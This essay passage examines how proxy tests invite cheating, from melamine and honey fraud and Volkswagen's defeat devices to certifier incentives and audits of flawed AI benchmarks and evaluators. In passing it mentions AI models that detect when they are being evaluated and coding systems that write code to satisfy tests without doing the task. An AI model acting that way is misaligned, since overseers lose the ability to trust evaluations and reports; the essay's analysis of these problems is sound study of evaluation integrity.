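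An alternative is to measure the nitrogen left in the liquid and reject milk with too much of it. Genuine milk usually contains 180 to 400 parts per million of urea, according to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*, so the limit can't be zero. At the upper end, this urea alone is counted as about 0.12% protein. A supplier whose milk is naturally low in urea can therefore add some and stay within a limit set high enough to accept genuine milk.

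Other tests use dyes that attach only to certain amino acids, the building blocks of protein, which melamine lacks. FAO's preferred method, recommended five years before the milk scandal, is to break the protein into amino acids and add up their weights. FAO was concerned with accurate nutrition tables, not fraud, and its total includes amino acids that were never part of a protein, so a seller could still raise the figure by adding a cheap one such as glycine. In New Hope Network's *Spiking*, a testing laboratory reported a similar shift in protein supplements, towards cheap, bland, non-toxic additives. These are much safer than melamine, but the buyer still doesn't get the protein.

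The nitrogen test remained in use despite melamine adulteration. In AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront*, Markus Lipp of the US Pharmacopeia pointed out that protein trade regulations name a specific method, generally Kjeldahl, so replacing it would mean changing all those regulations. A 2020 paper on whey powder, *Detecting Low Concentrations of Nitrogen-Based Adulterants in Whey Protein Powder Using Benchtop*, still listed nitrogen methods as the most common.

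### Honey and the carbon isotope test

Honey is mostly sugar, so adding sugar to it is hard to detect. EU law requires blossom honey to contain at least 60 grams of fructose and glucose per 100 grams, and generally no more than 5 grams of sucrose. A suitable syrup meets both requirements.

Laboratories found that syrup from maize or sugar cane differs from nectar sugar in its carbon. A small share of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than the usual carbon-12. Maize and sugar cane absorb carbon dioxide by a different chemical route from most flowering plants, so their sugar contains slightly more carbon-13. On the scale chemists use, nectar sugar is typically near −25 and maize syrup near −10. The protein in honey provides a baseline, because adding syrup changes the sugar but not the protein. If a fifth of the sugar comes from maize syrup, the sugar's average moves to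 about −22, while the protein stays near −25.

Rice, wheat and sugar beet absorb carbon the way flowers do, so their syrups are also near −25 and barely change the average, however much a seller adds.

Laboratories then began measuring each sugar in the honey separately. In genuine honey, the carbon in fructose, glucose and the larger sugars is nearly the same, but adding some syrups makes it differ. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describe this and later methods in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (2023). The chemists Elflein and Raezke had measured 451 authentic honeys and set limits meant to include 99.7% of genuine ones, such as a difference of no more than 1 unit between fructose and glucose. The method detects rice, wheat or beet syrup only when it makes up more than about 10%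 of the honey.

A third group of tests looks for residues of syrup production. Syrup makers use enzymes to cut up starch, which consists of long chains of glucose. If they leave some chains partly uncut, analysts can find fragments of ten or more glucose units. Mannose is another marker, though this sugar can also come from filtering honey through resin. Syrup makers can remove these residues by purifying the syrup further. Rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60 per kilogram depending on its purity, against €2.32 for imported honey, so even the purest syrup left a large profit.

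### The EU's border samples, 2021–22

Between November 2021 and February 2022, fifteen EU countries, Norway and Switzerland sent the JRC samples from 320 honey consignments, most of them taken at the border. The JRC judged 147 of them, or 46%, suspicious. These included 66 of 89 from China, 14 of 15 from Turkey and all ten from the United Kingdom, which had probably processed honey from elsewhere. An EU survey in 2015–17 found problems in 14%, but it used different methods, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

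The old comparison with protein did not help identify any suspicious honey. Ždiniaková and colleagues took this as a clear sign that sellers had stopped using maize and cane syrup. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) says only that the result may indicate this.

"Suspicious" meant that a sample had broken at least one of six rules. The tests showed whether a marker was present but not how much syrup the honey contained. The JRC's laboratory accreditation did not cover them, so a national authority that wanted to prosecute might have to test again. When the Commission published its answers, authorities had investigated 44 businesses and penalised seven (another passage gives nine).

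Searching sellers' premises was more useful for convicting them than chemical testing. Documents, computers and phone records showed investigators that exporters and importers had colluded. They had regularly sent blends of honey and syrup to accredited laboratories before shipping, and adjusted the recipe until it was likely to pass. A pass was uninformative because sellers could retest without penalty, and each test showed them what to change.

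### Cars that recognised the test

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel emissions in about 482,000 cars, as Automotive Fleet reported in *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). Software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on while they ran. In normal driving it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

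A laboratory emissions test runs a car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds, with the steering wheel almost still, unlike most real journeys. The instruments measured nitrogen oxides accurately, but it was wrong to assume that a car behaves the same on rollers as on the road. The same kind of assumption fails for AI models that detect when they are being evaluated. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

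### When a proxy test invites cheating

Nitrogen stood in for protein, a carbon ratio for the source of the sugar, and a laboratory drive for ordinary driving. Every test of this kind can be wrong, but that alone doesn't produce fraud. The seller must also know the method, as anyone could who read the Kjeldahl procedure or paid for a honey analysis. He must be able to predict which samples the tester will take and under what conditions. Finally, it must cost him less to fake the reading than to supply the quality. (AI coding systems that write programs to satisfy the tests without doing the task are in a similar position.)

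Hassall's microscope test shows why the cost matters. He published his descriptions of coffee cells, but a grocer could do little with them to cheat the test, because coffee cells came only from coffee. Used grounds might have passed, but they would have made weak coffee, which customers could taste.

For honey, a rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a seller replaces a share *x* of a consignment with syrup at €0.50 per kilogram, and the only penalty is losing the consignment. He saves 1.82*x* euros per kilogram and risks €2.32, so cheating pays if the chance of seizure is below

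*1.82x / 2.32 = 0.78x*.

A seller using 20% syrup breaks even if about 16% of his consignments are seized. During the EU operation, officials sampled about 15% of the consignments presented for import control. Even if their tests had been perfect and every failure had led to seizure, that seller would have roughly broken even, and one using 40% syrup would have made a profit. Fines or the loss of a customer would change the result.

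### What the countermeasures cost honest sellers

Using several markers makes cheating harder because a syrup has to pass all of them, but it also raises the chance that genuine honey fails one. If each of six independent rules wrongly failed 1% of genuine honeys, about 6% would fail at least one. The JRC report gives no combined false-fail rate for its six rules, so nobody can say how many of the 147 suspicious samples were genuine. Requiring at least two markers to call a sample suspicious would reduce false fails to about 0.15% in the same example. But only 44% of the suspicious samples had two or more, so the share of suspicious consignments would have fallen from 46% to about 20%, and some of the samples dropped would have been real fraud.

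The JRC also widened the limit between fructose and glucose from 1.0 to 1.33 to allow for measurement error. Genuine honey at 1.2 now passes, but so does honey blended with syrup. Some false fails would remain under any limit, because beekeepers may have to feed their bees syrup to get them through the winter, and any syrup left in the combs ends up in the honey.

Untargeted profiling is meant to catch adulterants that nobody has thought to test for. In nuclear magnetic resonance, the analyst places the honey in a strong magnet and records how the honey's hydrogen atoms respond to radio waves. Software then compares the resulting spectrum, which reflects many substances at once, with spectra of genuine honeys. To pass, a seller would have to imitate the whole spectrum instead of one number.

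The comparison can make an unusual but genuine honey look like a fake if the collection omits its region or plant. Honey packers and laboratories have argued about this for years, and the argument is hard to settle when a company owns the database and outsiders can't inspect it. The JRC used a commercial databank only in some cases, as supporting evidence. The scientists writing for IFT wanted shared libraries that cover the full range of authentic material, but variation in species, climate and processing makes these expensive to build, and a library that accepts more variety also makes it easier for fakes to pass.

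Changing a test without notice helps catch sellers who have prepared for a particular version. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks to find software that cheats emissions tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Road tests are harder to anticipate, but hills, weather and traffic affect the reading, so the same car can pass one day and fail the next. Partly for this reason, when the European Union introduced road tests in 2017, it at first allowed diesel cars 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The allowance protected honest manufacturers from false fails, but it also let a car emitting twice the limit pass.

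## Third-party certifiers and who pays them

Few honey buyers can measure carbon isotopes, so they depend on someone else to do it. A certifier is a third party that tests or inspects goods and reports the result to buyers. One laboratory can run tests for thousands of buyers who couldn't afford them individually. But a buyer who can't run the test usually can't tell whether the certifier ran it properly, or at all. Certification helps her only if the certifier has better reasons than the seller to tell the truth.

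Certification also costs money. Hoehn and Deaton (2004), in *The Welfare Consequences of Certified Labeling for Credence Attributes*, simulated markets in which a certified label separates goods such as dolphin-safe tuna from ordinary goods that look the same. When the label was free, the total gain was positive but small, and producers of the labelled good gained largely at the expense of other producers. Even a modest labelling cost could turn the total gain into a loss.

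The usual reason for trusting certifiers is that they want to protect their reputations. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars mostly assert this and have seldom studied how certification markets work, except in credit rating. Klein and Leffler's argument about sellers implies that reputation should restrain a certifier only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes.

### How little a monopoly certifier may reveal

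Even an honest certifier may choose to tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can measure quality perfectly and decides in advance what to publish. Lizzeri found that, in a range of settings, a monopolist earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

As a simplified example, suppose that goods are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and that only sellers know what each one is worth. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. Only sellers of goods worth more than $50 will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

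Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every item submitted. If buyers assume an uncertified item is worthless, every seller has to apply. Certified goods then sell for their average value, $50, and the certifier can charge almost that much. It earns nearly four times as much as before, and buyers have learned nothing. If some goods were worth less than nothing to buyers, the certifier would add a minimum standard to exclude them.

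The example depends on buyers thinking the worst of anything uncertified, which is unlikely where most goods carry no certificate. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival certifier could offer exact certificates to sellers of the best goods, who lose the most from being paid the average price.

Certifiers often publish only that a product passed. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety tester that typically keeps its exact results confidential. Shoppers can use a pass mark more easily than a page of measurements, so withholding the details isn't necessarily a way of extracting fees. But they can't tell from the mark whether a product barely passed.

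### Shopping for the best rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the top grade. The borrower, called the issuer, normally pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, an issuer could ask several agencies for a provisional rating and pay only those whose ratings it chose to publish.

Suppose that an agency wrongly gives a bad security the top rating 30% of the time. If an issuer consults three such agencies, whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

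*1 − 0.7³ = 0.657*,

or about 66%. Suppose also that each agency gives a good security the top rating 90% of the time, and that half of all securities are bad. With one agency, 25% of the top-rated securities are bad. With three agencies and only the best rating published, 40% are. If investors could see all three ratings and bought only securities with three top ratings, fewer than 4% of their purchases would be bad, though they would also pass over 27% of the good ones.

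Issuers can shop for a credit rating by approaching several agencies and publishing only the most favorable result. Agencies that use similar data will make similar mistakes, so issuers gain less from shopping than they would if the mistakes were independent. Shopping works only because the rejected ratings stay hidden. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* analyses a market in which investors can't see which agencies an issuer approached.

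*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that can lie, unlike the honest ones in the example. An agency examines a security and proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy the rating. The issuer never buys a bad one, because it would only lower the security's price, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good rating. Some investors understand this and others take ratings at face value. If a security with an inflated rating defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

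The agency therefore lies when its fee is larger than the expected cost of exposure. Suppose that 90% of the securities it judges to be bad really are bad, that 20% of bad securities default, and that its reputation is worth $10 million. A lie is then exposed 18% of the time and costs the agency $1.8 million on average, so any larger fee buys a false rating. In a boom, when perhaps 5% of bad securities default, any fee above $450,000 does. Bolton and his coauthors also expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, which raises the amount issuers will pay for a false rating.

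In this model two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if both are honest. If one rates a security good and the other bad, the issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors buy too much. Seeing both ratings would have helped them. Lizzeri viewed competition more favourably, partly because his certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, whereas rating agencies make no such commitment and the issuer decides what to publish.

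### AAA mortgage securities

To create a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the payments in ranked slices called tranches. The lowest tranches absorb losses first. If they make up 20% of the pool, the top tranche loses money only when losses exceed 20%. A rating agency uses a model to estimate how likely such losses are, and so how large the top tranche can be and still deserve a AAA rating. The issuer wants it as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on AAA securities. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is often made the same way from tranches of existing securities.

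Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its AAA rating to 42,625 mortgage securities, 9,029 of them in 2006. The chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave these figures at a hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, and said the agency's revenue from rating complex securities rose 523% from 1998 to 2007. According to the commission's final report, 83% of the 2006 AAA securities, about 7,500, were later downgraded.

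Other agencies' ratings fell too. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. A downgrade isn't a default, but the subcommittee found that the two largest agencies had cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk, the grades for speculative debt.

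### Biased ratings or honest mistakes

Failed ratings don't prove that the agencies were biased. Their models relied on a short history of risky mortgages, during which house prices had mostly risen. If borrowers default independently, losses above 20% of a large pool are very unlikely. But when house prices fall nationally, many borrowers default together. An honest agency that underestimated this effect would have misrated thousands of securities at once.

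However, the agencies departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its main model implied, by an average of 12.1%. CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model received the largest adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, but if they had in these cases, the adjusted ratings should not have done worse.

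Differences between two departments of the same agency are even harder to explain as an honest mistake. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the division that rated new CDOs with the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded later. Neither changes in the underlying assets nor the delay between the two departments' reports explained the difference.

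If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about 20% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria. Many of the CDOs that would have passed also did badly. The surveillance department was not perfectly neutral, since it worked for the same company. Still, bad incentives seem to have made the ratings worse than those the agency's own staff were able to produce, though much of the failure came from mistakes that both departments shared.

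The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. If issuers hide bad ratings, securities with only one published rating should do worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. In that case the issuer has no bad rating to hide, because both agencies give it the rating it wants.

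Competition among rating agencies can inflate ratings even where issuers have little chance to shop for a better one. Moody's and S&P rate almost every rated corporate bond, yet a study by Becker and Milbourn, which Bolton and his coauthors cite, found that ratings rose and became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

### What changed for the rating agencies

In June 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for an initial review whether or not they bought the rating. The agreement was reportedly for three years and covered only structured products such as mortgage securities. In Bolton and colleagues' model, payment in advance removes an agency's reason to lie, but issuers can still shop for a good rating and bury the bad ones. They therefore recommend that agencies also publish every rating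 an issuer commissions. They acknowledge that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so somebody has to check its methods.

The Securities and Exchange Commission made rating agencies disclose their past performance and barred them from consulting on products they rated. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 authorised broader reforms but did little to change who pays for ratings. The Senate subcommittee wanted the commission to rank agencies by accuracy, which would have made a good record more valuable without changing who paid.

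### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat let researchers observe what certifiers would report under different incentives, which is rarely possible. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years. No audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor for a false report.

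The price of an audit suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. A plant could therefore neither choose its auditor nor withhold the fee. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit,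 the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, but late in the second year the researchers back-checked some of them too, without warning. The limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, but in the back-checks, 59% exceeded it. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

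| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

(Here "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the permitted level.)

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Dividing the false reports by the number of readings that really exceeded a limit gives an approximate false-pass rate of 65% under the old system and 14% under the new one. (This assumes that auditors erred only in the plant's favour.)

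Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants and too small to distinguish from chance for air pollutants. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the overall difference, and limiting the effect of their readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

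The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly over the limit almost none.

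The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But without back-checks there would have been no measure of accuracy to reward, and auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. Duflo and her coauthors tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period.

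### When the reader bears the loss

Another way to get accurate tests is to have them run for people who lose money when the results are wrong. In the 1890s, when electric wiring was a new cause of fires, insurers in Chicago backed an engineer, William Henry Merrill, who in 1894 set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. If the laboratory passed a dangerous lamp, the insurers might have to pay for the fire. Failing a safe lamp cost them much less, so they had some reason to prefer tests that were too strict.

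Manufacturers later paid for the testing, just as issuers pay for credit ratings, so who pays can't be the whole explanation. Insurers still cared about the results, and because they investigated fires, they had a good chance of discovering a laboratory's mistakes.

Investors in mortgage securities also lost money on false passes, but they didn't police the agencies in the same way. Many were managing other people's savings, and Bolton and his coauthors note that a pension fund manager's pay may depend only slightly on how the investment turns out. Regulations that restricted some funds to highly rated securities also gave their managers a reason to accept ratings without question. Having investors pay for ratings might help. Duflo and her coauthors cite a comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings diverged more when the issuer-paid agency had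 more business at stake. But ratings are easy to share, so investors can use them without paying.

### Who pays and chooses AI evaluators

A customer of an AI company can try the product but can't easily find out whether the underlying model would help someone carry out a cyberattack if its safeguards failed. Testing this properly may require a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the company can provide. An outside evaluator may therefore need the company's cooperation even when the company isn't paying it.

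Unlike rating agencies, the two best-known AI evaluators are not paid by the companies whose products they assess. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a government body. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has said that it accepts access to models and free computing credits from companies but not payment for evaluations. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can still refuse it access to the next model, much as a Gujarat plant could hire another auditor.

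Companies that give evaluators access can also limit what they publish. OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, and required that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. If an evaluator kept such a condition secret, readers could not tell whether the evaluation had found no problems or the company had removed them from the report.

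In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Embedding should give evaluators better access, because they can watch a model during development instead of receiving a finished version for a few weeks. It may also make them less independent. Duflo and her coauthors cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

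Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to please its client as auditors in Gujarat had under the old system, and less to fear from a regulator.

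California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help buyers identify auditors and make it harder for a disgraced one to return under another name, but it does not by itself change who hires the auditor. Gujarat already certified its pollution auditors and could revoke their certification, and they still passed most of the readings that exceeded the limits.

The Gujarat reforms could be applied to AI, though nobody has tested them there. A public body could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from a fund to which all the companies contribute. A second team could repeat a random share of the tests. This is in one respect easier than with pollution, because a company can preserve the exact version of a model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Companies would also have to disclose every evaluation they commission. Otherwise, they could hire several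 evaluators and publish only the most flattering result.

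## How the test itself is tested: reference standards, proficiency rounds and test oracles

In Gujarat, engineers exposed false pollution readings by measuring the same chimneys again. Repeating a measurement catches invented numbers, but not a mistake both teams make, such as following the same faulty method. To find those mistakes, laboratories test their procedures on reference standards, which are samples whose true value is already known. Programmers and people who grade AI systems need reference standards too, but they often have no case where the correct output is known.

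### Blanks, spikes and certified materials

Suppose an analyst is measuring melamine in milk powder. She runs a blank, a powder that she knows contains no melamine, through every step of the procedure. If the blank reads 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, dirty equipment or something else in the powder is adding that much to her readings. She also adds a known amount of melamine to part of the sample, which analysts call spiking, and checks how much of it the procedure finds. If the sample reads 0.90 and the same powder with an extra 1.00 reads 1.70, the procedure finds only 80% of the melamine. Her best estimate for the sample is therefore

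*(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 1.06*.

The raw reading was under the limit of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant food, and the corrected one is over it.

A spiked sample can mislead, because melamine stirred into milk powder may be easier to extract than melamine that dried with the milk. Certified reference materials reduce this problem. A producer, often a national measurement institute, prepares a large, uniform batch of a real product and measures it by independent methods. It then sells small jars of the batch with a certificate that gives the measured value and its uncertainty. The US National Bureau of Standards started doing this in 1906 with cast iron for foundries.

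A result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to an agreed unit. In a melamine test, for example, the analyst calibrates her instrument with a melamine solution, the supplier checked that solution against a purer one, and someone weighed the pure melamine on a balance calibrated in kilograms. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory has to state. Traceability lets an outsider look for a comparison that went wrong, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result.

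The reference material must also behave like the samples the laboratory normally tests, a property medical laboratories call commutability. Freeze-dried blood serum can react differently from a patient's fresh serum, so an instrument that reads the reference correctly may still misread the patient's sample.

### Sending one sample to many laboratories

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. It gives each laboratory a score,

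*z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / accepted spread*,

where the accepted spread is the standard deviation that the organiser considers reasonable for that measurement. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction is not.

William Horwitz, a chemist at the FDA, worked out how much spread to expect. He and his colleagues examined studies in which many laboratories had analysed the same foods and drugs, and in 1980 they reported a simple pattern. If *C* is the share of the sample's weight that the substance makes up, the spread between laboratories, as a percentage of the average result, is roughly

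*2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ C)*.

The relative spread is about 2% for a pure substance and doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold. This held for very different substances and methods, although later rounds had a smaller spread than the formula predicts at concentrations well below one part per million.

For melamine at the 1 milligram limit, the formula gives 16%. A laboratory that reports 1.40 for a powder containing 1.00 has a *z* of 2.5, which is questionable. Laboratories that report 0.85 and 1.15 both score within 1 of zero, so both are competent, but they disagree about whether the powder is legal.

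The organiser of a proficiency round often uses the participants' typical result as the assigned value. Such a round can't detect an error that most participants share. If an organiser had sent out milk laced with melamine for protein testing in 2007, the laboratories would probably have agreed closely on a figure that was much too high.

In the United States, a 1988 law made proficiency testing compulsory for most medical tests. A laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four within set limits each time. A laboratory that is right 95% of the time passes about 98% of rounds, but one that is right only 70% of the time still passes 53%. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and regulators look for repeated failures. Laboratories also know which samples are tests, so they may take more care over them than over patients' samples.

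### Programs with no known right answer

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's output on a given input is correct. Elaine Weyuker (1982) pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that many programs have no practical oracle, often because they were written to find an answer that nobody knew. Earl Barr and colleagues (2015) reviewed the partial solutions in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

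A tester can give the same input to several programs that independent teams wrote for the same job. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used this method to test compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared their outputs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs without working out what any of the random programs should do.

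Agreement between independent teams is weaker evidence, because they make some of the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately from one description. In a million test runs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain.

Testers can also check relations that must hold between outputs. The clinic's texting script, for example, skips foreign phone numbers. Writing the same number with or without its country code should not change whether the patient gets a text. A tester who tries both forms will probably find the bug, even if she doesn't know how many texts the script should send. However, a script that never sends anything would also pass this check.

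The remaining method is human judgment, which is slow and varies between people. Many tests of AI systems use all three methods, often with another AI model in place of the human.

### Audits of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI models, with a grader that checks whether each answer is correct. The tasks and their reference answers work like certified samples, and the grader like the instrument. Several audits in 2026 found many faults in both.

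SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI created the set by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

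In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check three repairs but the description asks for only one.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word, presumably because it had seen them in training. Some passes may therefore reflect recall rather than problem-solving.

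OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, with a researcher making the final decision. Engineers working separately judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. People closely reviewed only the flagged tasks, so any fault the filter missed is still there.

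Most of the faults made good work fail, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. By the engineers' figures, about a quarter of the tasks had other kinds of fault, which tend to reject correct work, yet the best model passed 80.3%. Some models therefore seem to have guessed what the tests required, or remembered the original code, and so passed tests that a sound solution would often fail.

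Auditors disagree about the totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an audit of the whole set found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure covers only unsolvable tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares that answer with the stored one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42% after human review. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar, according to *The Epoch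 Brief* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 200 of 1,534 tasks, chosen at random | 34% |

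The BIRD figure comes from *SALUS* (2026). The sample was random, so it can be used to estimate the share of faulty tasks in the whole set, which is roughly 27% to 41%. The benchmark's team had since revised the set by hand, but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks in the sample unchanged.

Wrong reference answers matter little while models fail nearly every question. If a third of the answers are wrong, a model that should score 6% might score 4%, and nobody would notice. But a perfect model would score only 67%, and its makers would look for a weakness it doesn't have.

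In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent model failures from six benchmarks and attributed 194 to the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. One grader compared answers by their written form and gave no marks for *P/(3√6)* because the reference was *√6P/18*, an equal expression. One question about a quantum system left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

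On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that a model had failed on every attempt. This could reveal correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct because they matched a wrong reference. Those stayed in the score, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47% to 79%, partly because the researchers dropped 86 of the 202 questions.

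### Language models as judges

A simple program can compare numbers, but it can't determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound. Researchers often use another language model for that, because experts are slow and expensive.

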